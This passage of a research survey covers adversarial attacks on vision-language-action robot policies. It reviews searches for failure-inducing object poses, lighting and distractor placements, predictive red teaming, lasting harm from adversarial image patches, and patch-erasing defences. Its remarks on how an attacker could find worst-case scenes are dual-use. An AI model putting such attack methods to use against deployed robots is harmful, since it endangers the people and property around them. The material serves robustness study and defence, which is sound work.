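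### Average scenes and worst scenes

All of these success rates are averages over many scenes. If $p(x)$ is the chance of success in scene $x$, the studies estimate $\mathbb{E}_x[p(x)]$, while an attacker who can arrange the table cares about $\min_x p(x)$. In Li and colleagues' cluttered scenes, π0.5 succeeded 61% of the time. If it had a 61% chance in every scene, rearranging the objects would gain the attacker nothing. But the average would be the same if the policy always succeeded in 61% of the scenes and always failed in the rest, and then the attacker would only need to find one scene where it fails.

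Guru and colleagues compared three policies on the same 1,000 scenes. If the policies' successes had been independent, all three would have succeeded in about 5.5 scenes, but they did in 38. This suggests that some scenes are easier or harder for all three, so an arrangement that makes one policy fail may also make another fail.

Even within a single scene, a policy's success depends partly on chance. Cowling accidentally ran the same block of ten Diffusion Policy rollouts twice in similar light. The policy succeeded seven times in both blocks, but the outcome matched at only six of the ten ball positions, about what chance would produce. An attacker searching for the worst arrangement of objects would therefore have to test each one several times to tell whether it caused the failures or they happened by chance.

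## Searching for the worst object placement, lighting and surface appearance

Testers and attackers have to search for the scene in which a policy performs worst. Texture attacks can follow gradients through a renderer, but moving an object also changes what the arm can reach and bump into, which those gradients don't capture. Often the only feedback is whether the robot finished the task.

### Minimizing a noisy success rate

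Let $\theta$ be a list of scene parameters, such as the position of a mug and the direction of a lamp, and let $\Theta$ contain every setting that is physically possible. If $p(\theta)$ is the policy's chance of success in that scene, the search is for

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta\in\Theta}p(\theta),\qquad\text{using the estimate}\quad \hat p(\theta)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}Y_j(\theta),$$

where $Y_j$ is 1 if rollout $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails.

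Random trials are a good way to start. If 2% of layouts always break the policy, the chance that 100 random layouts include at least one of them is $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%.

Rarer failures are much harder to find this way. Suppose a policy fails only when five parameters each fall in a particular fifth of their range. Such layouts make up $0.2^5$, or 0.032%, of the total. A hundred random trials then have a 3% chance of finding one, and it would take about 9,400 trials to raise the chance to 95%. A guided search can do better if the robot becomes less reliable when only some of the parameters, say three of the five, are in their failure ranges, but it has nothing to follow if the policy works perfectly until all five are.

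Noise can make a search find a bad layout where none exists. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time in every layout, and a tester runs 100 layouts four times each, about five layouts will fail at least twice by chance. The tester needs new rollouts of those five to learn that they are no worse than the rest.

The search also has to be limited to scenes in which the task is still possible. Otherwise, it could put the target out of reach, where the policy would fail every time.

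### Eva-VLA

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, searched for bad scenes in LIBERO. (They are a different team from those behind LIBERO and the adversarial tablecloth.) They ran three separate searches:

- **Object pose.** Three angles describe how an important object is turned.
- **Lighting.** Four numbers give the position, radius and intensity of a bright spot that fades outward as a Gaussian.
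- **Pictures on the table.** Two coordinates place an ordinary image, such as a barcode, in the texture of the tabletop. Liu and colleagues call this an adversarial patch, but they optimize only its position and leave its pixels alone.

The optimizer is CMA-ES, a standard method for problems without gradients. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over the parameters, with mean $\mu$, step size $\sigma$ and covariance $C$, and repeats three steps:

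1. Draw candidates $\theta_i\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2C)$.
2. Score and rank them.
3. Move the mean to a weighted average, $\mu\leftarrow\sum_i w_i\theta_i$, that favours the best candidates, and stretch $C$ along the directions in which they lie.

With 10 candidates in each of 50 rounds, one search scores up to 500 settings. Each setting's score is the negative cosine similarity between the policy's actions in the altered scene and those in the original, summed over the actions, so the search favors scenes that change what the robot does. This score provides more information than a single success or failure, but it can mislead when the object's orientation changes, because a good policy should also act differently if a handle points the other way.

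The table shows failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites. In each pair, the first figure is for random settings and the second is for the settings the search found.

| Policy | Unchanged | Object pose | Lighting | Picture on table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56% → 83% | 38% → 63% | 33% → 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42% → 68% | 26% → 48% | 21% → 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% → 88% | 12.5% → 34.5% | 14.3% → 63.8% |
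| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35% → 86% | 5% → 12% | 12% → 46% |

A randomly placed picture raised π0.5's failure rate by 8 percentage points, and one placed by the search raised it by 42, even though the picture's pixels were not optimized. Even the worst lighting the search found had little effect on π0.5, which agrees with other evidence that this policy tolerates changes in light.

The worst settings also fall within a narrow range. On the Spatial suite, π0.5 failed in 98% of rollouts with object poses drawn from the distribution the search found. When Liu and colleagues widened that distribution tenfold, the failure rate dropped to 18%, the same as for random poses.

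These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of guidance, though. The random figures appear to be averages, while the guided figures come from the worst setting found in up to 500 evaluations. A fairer baseline would draw 500 random settings, score them in the same way, and keep the worst.

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, gave both kinds of search the same budget of 200 rollouts and repeated each search ten times. Their method chooses which of seven objects the robot must pick up and where it lies. After each rollout, it retrains a random forest (a classifier built from many decision trees) to predict failures. It then picks the next scene by

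$$\text{score}=\alpha\,p_{\text{fail}}+(1-\alpha)\,d,\qquad \alpha=\min(0.85,\;i/N),$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the predicted chance of failure, $d$ is the scaled distance from the scenes already tried, and $i$ counts the rollouts so far out of $N$. The search therefore explores at first and later concentrates on likely failures.

For π0, this raised the share of failed rollouts from 54.0% under random testing to 73.7%. For GR00T-N1.6, another VLA, a variant of the method raised the share from 35.6% to 65.3%. The variant ranks scenes by their distance from earlier ones, then runs the first one that the forest predicts will fail. Choosing scenes by distance alone gave 36.5%, so the gain came from the predictions. OpenVLA failed in 95.3% of random tests, which left almost no room for a guided search to raise the share.

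### Could the robot still have done the task?

Neither study's main text reports checking whether the task was still possible in the scenes where the policy failed. If part of the table in the *FATE-VLA* tests is hard for the arm to reach, a guided search would soon settle on that area and keep placing objects there.

In Eva-VLA, whether the robot can still do the task depends on what changed. A picture in the tabletop doesn't block the arm or hide an object, so the task stays physically possible. The lighting search excludes complete overexposure and darkness, so the cameras should still receive usable images.

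Rotating an object may make it harder to grasp. The first version of the paper allowed rotation only about the vertical axis, by up to 90 degrees either way. A 2026 revision, the source of the figures above, allows rotation about all three axes. But the average OpenVLA results in the two versions differ by no more than half a percentage point, so it is unclear which rotation limits produced them.

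After Liu and colleagues trained π0.5 on scenes from their searches, its failure rate fell from 85.8% to 56.8% under the worst object poses and from 45.5% to 24.3% with pictures on the table. At least some of the original failures were therefore probably avoidable, but the remaining 56.8% could include scenes that no policy could solve. Having a person or a motion planner attempt the remaining failed scenes would settle the question. Even the simple filter that Rasouli and colleagues applied to random clutter, which rejected scenes where the gripper had no room, would remove the worst cases.

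Liu and colleagues also produced failures of all three kinds on a real AgileX Piper arm, but the main text gives no success rates for those tests.

### Predicting failures without running the robot

Running hundreds of rollouts is practical in a simulator but slow on a real arm, where someone has to reset the table each time. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this work with RoboART, a system that edits recorded images to estimate how much a change would hurt a policy before anyone makes it physically.

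The tester writes an instruction such as "add a large black trash can at the edge of the pink mat". An image generator applies it to the first camera frames of recorded attempts and produces four versions of each. A vision-language model chooses the best version, or rejects all four if none matches the instruction.

The prediction rests on how unfamiliar the edited images look to the policy. Let $\phi(o)$ be the policy's internal features for image $o$. In a diffusion policy, these are the features that guide the denoising. The unfamiliarity score is the average cosine distance to the $m$ most similar ordinary images:

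$$s(o)=\frac1m\sum_{i\in\text{nearest }m}\big(1-\cos(\phi(o),\phi(o_i))\big).$$

RoboART then sets a threshold $\tau$ so that the share of ordinary images above it roughly equals the policy's ordinary failure rate. The predicted success rate under a change $f$ is

$$\hat R_f=1-\frac{\text{number of edited images with }s(o)>\tau}{\text{number of edited images}}.$$

Suppose a policy normally succeeds 65% of the time and the tester has 100 ordinary images that were not used in training. The method sets $\tau$ at the 66th smallest score, so 34 images score above it. If 90 of 100 images edited to show blue light score above $\tau$, the predicted success rate in blue light is 10%.

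This calculation assumes that a change raises the failure rate by about as much as it raises the share of unfamiliar images. It does not identify which attempts will fail.

#### The hardware test

Majumdar and colleagues tested this assumption on a real Kuka arm with an overhead camera and a wrist camera. They used more than 3,000 demonstrations to train two grasping policies, an ordinary diffusion policy and one that also used a motion planner for large movements. Both succeeded about 65% of the time under normal conditions.

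The team made predictions for 12 changes: three colours of light, three table colours, four added objects, a person near the table and a different table height. They then ran each policy at least 20 times under each change, for more than 500 trials in total.

| Policy | Average error in predicted success rate | Rank correlation with real results |
|---|---|---|
| With motion planner | 0.10 | 0.8 |
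| Ordinary diffusion | 0.19 | 0.7 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that RoboART had ranked all 12 changes correctly. Its ranking was useful and not always obvious. For example, it correctly predicted that changing the table height would do more harm than having a person stand close by. The change in table height cut success to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

The predicted success rates are less reliable. If the predictions were perfect, 20 trials per condition would produce an average error of at most about 0.09. The first policy's error is close to that level and the second's is about twice as large, although Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 0.19 as roughly within the noise of 20 trials.

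To test whether the editing caused the errors, the team repeated the predictions with real photographs of the changed scenes. The errors were 0.20 and 0.21, no better than with edited images. This comparison is noisy because it used only about 20 photographs per condition, compared with 100 edited images, but it suggests that more realistic editing alone wouldn't fix the predictions.

The method also evaluates only the start of an attempt, so its prediction doesn't account for the closed loop. A distractor that causes trouble once the wrist camera comes close may look harmless in the first frame. The edits don't change shadows realistically, and they can give an added object different shapes in the two camera views.

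RoboART ranks conditions that a person has listed in advance. It doesn't search for the most harmful position for the trash can or for a single worst scene. Majumdar and colleagues leave iterative search for new conditions to future work. An attacker could use the ranking to decide whether to change the lamp or the tablecloth, then search for the most harmful version of that change.

The task was still possible in the three conditions that RoboART had ranked worst for the policy with the motion planner. The team collected about 100 demonstrations in each, and training on them raised the policy's success rate there by a factor of two to seven.

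### Where to put one harmless object

Very little work has searched for the most disruptive place to put an ordinary object that the robot should ignore. Yang and colleagues optimized the surface pattern of a ball, and *FATE-VLA* moves the object the robot has to pick up. The closest match is *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models* by An, He and colleagues (2026; not the *FlowHijack* team), which varies only the position of one distractor in the scene.

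An and colleagues tested five VLAs on LIBERO and four of them on a second simulated benchmark, VLA-Arena. Averaged over all distractor positions, the policies failed in 15% to 58% of rollouts, and the failures clustered in particular areas of the table. π0.5 failed 31% of the time on LIBERO, while other teams measured failure rates of 3% to 4% for it without a distractor. The comparison is only approximate because An and colleagues don't report that baseline for their own scenes.

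Their search divides the table into 49 squares and runs 20 rollouts with the distractor in each, 980 in total. It then compares each square with the rest of the table. If $c$ of $n$ rollouts failed in the square and $C$ of $N$ failed elsewhere, the score is

$$\mathrm{LLR}=\ell(c,n)+\ell(C,N)-\ell(c+C,\,n+N),\qquad \ell(c,n)=c\ln\frac{c}{n}+(n-c)\ln\frac{n-c}{n}.$$

Each square's score is the log-likelihood ratio between two explanations of the results, one in which the square has its own failure rate and one in which it shares a rate with the rest of the table. For example, 12 failures out of 20 in one square and 240 out of 960 elsewhere give a score of about 5.3, which means the results are about 200 times as likely if the square has its own rate. Squares with lower failure rates than their surroundings score zero.

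The method returns the seven highest-scoring squares. To check them, An and colleagues mapped the table on a finer grid, using about ten times as many rollouts. The F1 score combines the share of returned squares that are correct with the share of true blind spots that the search found.

| Search with 980 rollouts | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Random positions | 0.41 |
| 5 rollouts per square, the rest in the 10 worst squares | 0.50 |
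| 20 rollouts per square | 0.68 |

An adaptive search can fail when it relies on too few rollouts. If the policy fails half the time in a square, there is a 19% chance of seeing at most one failure in five rollouts, so the search may abandon that square too soon.

The poor result for random positions is harder to explain. Spreading 980 random positions over 49 squares also puts about 20 in each. The count usually varies between 11 and 29, which should hardly matter. Some of the gap may be luck, since the paper reports no repeated searches, or it may come from a different way of ranking the squares. The choice of 49 squares may also have helped, because a 7-by-7 grid lines up exactly with the 14-by-14 reference map and the other grids the team tried don't.

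The method always returns seven squares, so it would report seven blind spots even for a policy that had none. For UniVLA, the most reliable of the five policies on LIBERO, only two of the seven squares were correct. But an attacker needs only one bad position and could retest the top few squares to find it.

People operating the simulated arm by remote control completed the task with the distractor inside the blind spots, so those scenes were solvable. Training on their demonstrations reduced overall failure rates by 40% to 85%.

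The reason the distractor does harm is less clear. Some blind spots may lie in the arm's usual path, where the policy would hit an object that a person could steer around. But the blind spots differed between policies, which suggests that the task's geometry doesn't explain them all.

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) suggests that policies also fail because they learn where to reach as well as what to reach for. In its tests, success collapsed across models when a distractor stood at the target's familiar position, and the robot more often touched only the distractor. Objects in the arm's path reduced success the second most, while distractors that resembled the target in colour or shape had relatively little effect. People chose these placements by hand, but the results suggest that an attacker could start by putting an object where the target usually stands.

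An attack can also aim only to obstruct the robot physically. *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026) places a limited number of obstacles to cover as much of the task-relevant space as possible. It targets conventional motion planners, so its results provide little evidence about whether an object misleads a learned policy's vision.

### Changing 25 parameters at once

An even grid is practical for two coordinates but not for many. With 25 parameters and only two values for each, a full grid would have more than 33 million scenes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, searched a 25-parameter space with 3,200 rollouts. Their method, Q-DEG, varies the object positions, the light position, the colours of the table and reflections, and the camera's position and angle.

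Q-DEG takes two steps to keep the scenes solvable. If a proposed scene contradicts the instruction, the method moves the objects as little as possible to repair it. For example, if the instruction is "pick up the bowl next to the plate" and the two are apart, it moves them back together. It then runs the policy four times and gives the scene a failure score of zero if all four rollouts fail.

The policy under attack has therefore solved every counted scene at least once. This is strong evidence that the task is possible, but it also limits the search. No counted scene can have a measured failure rate above 75%, and a scene in which the policy succeeds 10% of the time has a 66% chance of being thrown out.

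The second aim is variety. CMA-ES on its own tends to settle on one kind of bad scene. Q-DEG sorts scenes into cells according to the policy's internal features at the start of a rollout, and each cell has a threshold $t$ that starts at zero. A scene with failure score $F$ earns $F-t$, and the threshold then rises:

$$t\leftarrow 0.9\,t+0.1\max(F,t).$$

The first scene in a cell with a 75% failure score earns a reward of 0.75. After ten such scenes, the cell's threshold has risen to about 0.49, so the next one earns only 0.26, which encourages the search to move elsewhere.

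Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with plain CMA-ES and with random scenes close to the original. The table gives success rates on LIBERO's Spatial suite. For each search method, the team ran new rollouts in scenes where the policy had earlier succeeded at least once and failed at least once.

| Scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Random, close to the original | 29.2% | 56.3% | 77.4% |
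| CMA-ES | 27.9% | 45.8% | 55.0% |
| Q-DEG | 54.8% | 47.2% | 38.0% |

Guidance made the largest difference for π0.5, the policy most robust to random changes. π0-FAST was so fragile that random scenes reduced its performance more than Q-DEG's scenes did, perhaps because Q-DEG also rewards variety. After training on its own successful rollouts from the Q-DEG search, π0.5 succeeded in 81.8% of the Q-DEG scenes, so a better policy could handle most of them.

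When Zhao and colleagues drew scenes evenly from the full range of every parameter, the policies failed so consistently that few scenes met the solvability rule. Out of 800 scenes, an average of 179 met it for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST. Without this rule, a tester would have counted every failure and judged the random search a great success, not knowing how many of the scenes were impossible.

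Q-DEG's results don't show how much harm object placement does by itself, because the camera, light and colours change at the same time. The separate effect matters because someone who can only leave objects on a table can't move the robot's camera. Resetting one group of parameters at a time in each scene the search found would show which changes the policy could not handle.

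## What remains after the patch is removed

Removing a patch restores the camera image, but the arm is still where the patch sent it. The policy may correct its course, as it did when Lee and colleagues' bottle left the wrist camera's view. But if the demonstrations never covered the arm's new position, the policy may keep making mistakes even with a clean view.

### How small errors compound

Researchers call this build-up of mistakes compounding error, and they studied it long before anyone attacked robot policies with patches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step as long as it sees situations like those the expert demonstrated. After its first error, it may face unfamiliar situations and get every later step wrong. In a task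 of $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can therefore reach about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon\;\le\;T^2\varepsilon.$$

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is about 5 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors had no consequences.

If the expert could get back on course within a few steps of an error, and each error adds a cost of at most $u$, the total is at most $uT\varepsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the task length $T$. But $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself brings about, and flawless demonstrations contain little information about those. Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, is to run the learned policy, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and add the answers to the training data.

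Counting mistakes suits a policy that chooses from a short list of actions. A continuous action is almost never exactly right, so it matters more whether small deviations grow. A 1 mm deviation that grows by 5% per step reaches 13 cm after 100 steps, while one that shrinks by 5% per step almost disappears. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task even when deviations die out under the expert's control. The proof concerns worst cases and policies that respond smoothly to what they observe, and diffusion policies and action chunks can avoid this exponential growth.

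Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough action chunks prevent deviations from growing exponentially if the deviations would die out without feedback from the policy. If they wouldn't, adding noise to the expert's actions during recording helps because the demonstrations then include corrections.

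### Whether new observations undo an error

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested how single errors develop in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. From a saved state, Goyal changed one action by about as much as the policy usually errs and compared the resulting run with an undisturbed one. If $y_j$ and $\tilde y_j$ describe the two runs after $j$ steps, the growth rate $\lambda$ comes from fitting

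$$\log\|y_j-\tilde y_j\|\approx\alpha+\lambda j.$$

An error counts as growing if, at this rate, it would at least double over 24 steps, and as shrinking if it would fall to half or less. Both labels require a measurement precise enough to determine the direction of change.

When the robot carried out its planned actions without taking new observations, errors grew in 3% to 31% of states, depending on the task, and shrank in at most 5.5%. In the remaining states, errors neither clearly grew nor clearly shrank. When the policy took a new observation after every step, many of the growing errors stopped growing, but errors clearly shrank in only 3 to 88 states per task. The condition in Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for chunks therefore seems to hold in few of these states.

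An error can persist without ruining the task. A gripper that arrives 1 cm to the left of its usual path may still pick up the bowl. Goyal also introduced only one error of ordinary size, whereas a patch adds new and often larger errors for as long as it stays in view.

Larger disturbances are much harder to overcome. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started policies from more than 2,000 states in which a policy had already gone wrong without any attack, for example by missing a grasp or knocking over an object. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 94% to 98% of ordinary LIBERO tasks but recovered from only 16% to 33% of these states. It recovered in 39% to 57% of cases where a plain retry would have been enough, but in at most 9% of those where it first had to clear an obstruction. The scores are low partly because the benchmark deliberately collects states from which simply carrying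 on doesn't work.

Recovery became less likely as Liu and colleagues increased the action chunk from 4 to 32 steps. With longer chunks, the policy receives new images less often, so it has fewer chances to correct its errors once the patch is gone. Patil and colleagues had found that longer chunks helped under constant attack, when each new image brings a new error.

Even clean observations have a drawback, because they show the results of the policy's own errors. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that on 90 LIBERO tasks, a policy that always acted on an observation several steps old did at least as well as one that executed action chunks. They attribute this partly to reduced compounding error and partly to the fact that human demonstrators also act on what they saw a moment earlier.

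### Removing the patch partway through a task

Two earlier tests stopped a disturbance before the task ended. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated arm, released it after a number of steps, and let the policy continue. The longer the joint stayed locked, the less often the robot completed its task.

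The other test, in *ARB4WM*, has little bearing on manipulation. *ARB4WM* added faint noise to the whole image during either the first or the second half of an episode, in four tasks from a general control benchmark. Early attacks did more harm. An agent called R2-Dreamer scored 0.71 on average under early attacks and 0.78 under late ones. But such agents carry a memory from frame to frame, so the damage may have persisted in the memory rather than in the scene.

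Neither test shows whether an optimized patch leaves the robot in a worse state than any other disturbance of the same duration. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) investigated this for OpenVLA-OFT. Because this policy acts only on its current observation, any harm that outlasts the patch must lie in the state of the arm and the objects. They used the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack of Xu and colleagues, pasting a 50-by-50-pixel patch at a fixed place in both camera images.

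A patch may be visible for some time before it matters, so the clock starts when it first clearly changes the robot's actions. At the start of each action chunk, the researchers ran the policy on the same scene with and without the patch and computed the mean absolute difference

$$\rho_t=\frac1D\big\|\pi(o_t^{\delta})-\pi(o_t)\big\|_1,$$

where $o_t$ is the clean observation, $o_t^{\delta}$ the patched one, and $D$ the number of values in the action. The onset is the first of two consecutive chunks in which $\rho_t$ exceeds a threshold that random patches cross only 5% of the time.

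The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the task with the patch and save the complete state at the onset and one, two and five chunks later.
2. Restore one of these states and remove the patch.
3. Let the same policy continue with the number of steps it had left at that point.
4. Record whether it completes the task.

A chunk lasts eight steps, or 0.4 seconds, so five chunks are two seconds of attack.

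Restoring the state exactly was difficult because LIBERO's standard snapshot omits the gripper's internal command, the observation at the moment of saving, and some variables that determine where fixtures appear. Without the gripper's command, the first resumed action could change by 0.148 on the normalized scale. Missing fixture variables changed some pixels by up to 198 brightness levels out of 255, even though the physics state was identical. Wu and colleagues also saved these quantities and accepted a saved state only if replaying it reproduced the original actions, the final step and the outcome. Without this check, a faulty restoration could have looked like lasting damage from the patch.

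### What each control rules out

In the four controls, the robot reaches the same point in the episode by other means. It then continues with a clean view and the same number of steps left.

| Control | Before the patch is removed | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No disturbance | Too few steps were left to finish |
| Random patch | Random pixels of the same size in the same place | Covering part of the view did the harm |
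| Matched size | Clean images, but every chunk's actions receive a random error as large as the patch's | Large errors are enough |
| Fixed direction | The same, with one random direction kept for the whole episode | Large errors that keep pushing the same way are enough |

For the last two controls, the added error is

$$\eta_t=\rho_t\,\frac{u}{m(u)},$$

where $u$ is a random direction in the space of actions and $m(u)$ is the mean absolute value of its entries. The matched-size control draws a new $u$ for every chunk, and the fixed-direction control draws one per episode. Both take $\rho_t$ from the attacked run of the same episode, so their errors grow and shrink along with the patch's.

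### Recovery after up to two seconds

The table shows how often the robot completed its task after the patch or other disturbance ended. The two columns before the episode count show the controls that add errors directly to the actions.

| Suite and duration | Adversarial patch | Random patch | Matched size | Fixed direction | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, at onset | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 92.2% | 77 |
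| Long, 1 chunk later | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 75 |
| Long, 2 chunks later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 74 |
| Long, 5 chunks later | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 87.0% | 69 |
| Goal, at onset | 96.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 93 |
| Goal, 1 chunk later | 93.5% | 97.8% | 94.6% | 96.7% | 92 |
| Goal, 2 chunks later | 75.0% | 96.7% | 95.7% | 92.4% | 92 |
| Goal, 5 chunks later | 39.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 85.4% | 89 |

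After five chunks, the robot recovered from the adversarial patch less than half as often as from any control. On Long, the gap to the fixed-direction control is 50.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 37.7 to 62.3. The gap is positive in all ten Long tasks and nine of the ten Goal tasks, and zero in the remaining Goal task, so a few unusual tasks can't explain it.

The clean control always succeeded, although the policy normally completes 91% of Long tasks. The comparison therefore probably includes only episodes that the policy can solve without a patch. Such a selection would make the control's perfect score less informative, but it wouldn't favour one disturbance over another.

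Removing the patch after two seconds still helps the policy. With the patch in place throughout, success over 100 episodes was 9% on Long and 20% on Goal.

On Goal, the patch had done little lasting harm by the onset or one chunk later. Onset there is typically at step 10, before the robot has touched anything. On Long, it is typically at step 58, and recovery from that point is already lower, perhaps because errors too small to cross the threshold had added up.

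The effect also appears in the original OpenVLA, which outputs actions as tokens. At the onset, it recovered in 29.4% of 34 episodes with the adversarial patch and 55.9% with a random one. After the equivalent of five chunks, the rates were 3.0% and 42.4% of 33 episodes. The random patch also does considerable harm to this model. Wu and colleagues didn't run the two action-error controls on it, so the result shows that the pattern matters, but not that its effect goes beyond the size and persistence of the action errors. The two models also share a backbone, so the finding may not extend to other families such as π0.

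### Running out of steps

The attacked robot pushed no object out of the workspace, and every failed run ended because the policy used up its remaining steps. On Long, the robot was in contact with the scene for an average of 8.9 steps with the adversarial patch, 3.9 with a random patch and 0.5 without one. On Goal, contact was negligible in every condition, yet recovery still fell to 39.3%, so sending the arm to the wrong place is apparently enough to reduce recovery, even when no object is moved.

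Lost time is unlikely to be the main cause, because five chunks are only 40 steps and the controls lost the same number. But a policy that runs out of steps might be making slow progress or repeating a useless motion. Giving it a few hundred extra steps would distinguish the two cases.

### Why coherent errors are not the whole explanation

Errors that keep pointing the same way move the arm farther than errors that partly cancel. Wu and colleagues measured this coherence as the cosine similarity between the errors in neighbouring chunks, which is 1 for errors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.81 with the adversarial patch and 0.37 with the random patch on Long, and 0.70 and 0.24 on Goal.

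A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that all errors have the same size and that their correlation falls geometrically, from $r$ between neighbours to $r^2$ two chunks apart and so on. Over a long run, the typical drift compared with that of independent errors is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{1-r}},$$

which gives 3.1 for $r=0.81$ and 1.5 for $r=0.37$. Five chunks are too few to reach these values. Over five errors, the same model gives ratios of 1.9 and 1.3.

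Drift is not the whole explanation, because the control that should drift the most did less harm than the patch. The fixed-direction control's errors never cancel, so in this model it drifts 2.2 times as far as independent errors over five chunks, and farther than the adversarial patch. Yet the robot recovered from it in 87.0% of Long episodes and 85.4% of Goal episodes, compared with 36.2% and 39.3% after the patch.

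Wu and colleagues don't identify what else makes the patch so harmful. The direction of the error may matter. A random direction spreads the error over position, rotation and the gripper command, whereas the patch may concentrate it where it does the most damage. The DRIFT patch, for example, made π0 close its gripper long before it reached the bowl. Another control could test this by replaying the patch's average error from other episodes.

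The patch's errors can also change with the scene. When a fixed push moves the arm off course, the policy's next action can include a correction, and the push does not change to offset it. The patch's error depends on the new image, so it may cancel that correction. This would happen if the patched policy repeated the same motion wherever the arm was.

The two action-error controls may also be slightly too mild, because the researchers added the errors before cutting actions off at the robot's limits, which could remove part of a large error. This probably can't explain a 50-point gap, but reporting the errors after the cutoff would show whether it does.

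### How much a late response can save

Wu and colleagues also trained a recovery adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how OpenVLA-OFT acts when it sees a patch. They collected states from one, two and five chunks after the onset and kept those from which the original policy succeeded without the patch and failed with it. This left 151 of 303 states on Long and 198 of 348 on Goal. Training then minimized

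$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big\|\pi_\theta(o_s^{\delta})-\pi_0(o_s)\big\|_1+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}.$$

The adapted policy $\pi_\theta$ is given a view containing the patch and trained to reproduce what the original policy $\pi_0$ would do with a clean view of the same state $s$. The second term trains the policy on ordinary demonstrations so that it keeps its normal skills.

The team tested the adapter by switching it on at a fixed delay after the onset, with the patch still in view. They used new patches, optimized on different data. The table compares the adapter with three other training methods. Adversarial fine-tuning pastes patches onto ordinary demonstration frames, and the single-delay version uses only attacked states from one chunk after the onset.

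| Suite and delay | Original policy | Ordinary image changes | Adversarial fine-tuning | Adapter, single delay | Recovery adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, 1 chunk | 7.7% | 7.7% | 48.7% | 41.0% | 47.4% |
| Long, 5 chunks | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 20.5% |
| Goal, 1 chunk | 21.4% | 21.4% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 88.1% |
| Goal, 5 chunks | 21.4% | 21.4% | 45.2% | 40.5% | 39.3% |

Increasing the delay from 0.4 to two seconds roughly halves the success rate of each of the three methods that trained on patches, a far larger effect than the choice among them. Wu and colleagues state that their adapter does not beat plain adversarial fine-tuning. With only 26 test episodes on Long and 28 on Goal, repeated for three training runs, small differences between the methods mean little.

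The training target may explain why the attacked states brought no visible advantage. The adapter learns to act as if the patch weren't there, but it learns no new way to get back on course, so it should do about as well as the original policy does once the patch is gone. On Goal, the two are close: the adapter reaches 88.1% and the original policy 93.5% after one chunk, and both reach 39.3% after five. On Long, the adapter falls short, with 47.4% against 70.7% after one chunk and 20.5% against 36.2% after five. The comparison is rough because the episodes and patches differ.

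Better recovery from the late states would require training data that show how to recover from them. Liu and colleagues recorded 3,184 human demonstrations of recovery from ordinary failures and added them to OpenVLA-OFT's training data, but recovery improved by only 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the suite. Nobody has yet run Wu and colleagues' test on a policy trained with DAgger or with noisy demonstrations.

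The evidence for lasting harm comes from one family of digital patches, tested in two simulated suites and kept in full view until they were removed. A printed patch might do less damage in two seconds. It might also go in and out of view several times as the arm passes over it or the wrist camera turns, giving the policy short periods of clean images in which to recover. The test removes the patch once and doesn't bring it back, so it doesn't show whether those periods would be long enough for recovery.

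## Defences for robot policies under patch attack

A two-second attack can leave a robot arm in a position from which it rarely recovers, so a defence has to work while the robot is moving. Researchers have tried erasing the patch from each camera image, retraining the vision encoder to ignore patches, and proving that no patch below a certain size can change the robot's actions much. An attacker who knows the defence can optimize a new patch against it, so tests that use patches made without knowledge of the defence may greatly overstate the protection. *CertMask* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, warns that defences without a proven guarantee often fail against attackers who adapt.

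### Erasing the patch with RECLAIM

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, edit the suspicious part of each image before OpenVLA receives it. They leave the policy's weights unchanged and use no second network. Optimized patches attract much of the vision encoder's attention, but so do the gripper and the object it has to grasp. The method separates them as follows:

1. Track the encoder's attention over time and score each part of the image by its average attention divided by its variation. Steady attention scores high.
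2. Use the joint angles, the robot's known shape and the camera's calibration to work out where the arm should appear, and lower the scores there.
3. Pick up to five high-scoring regions and try nine edits on them, such as blurring, painting them grey or filling them in from their surroundings.
4. Run the policy on the edited images and keep the best edit, or none if no edit passes the checks.

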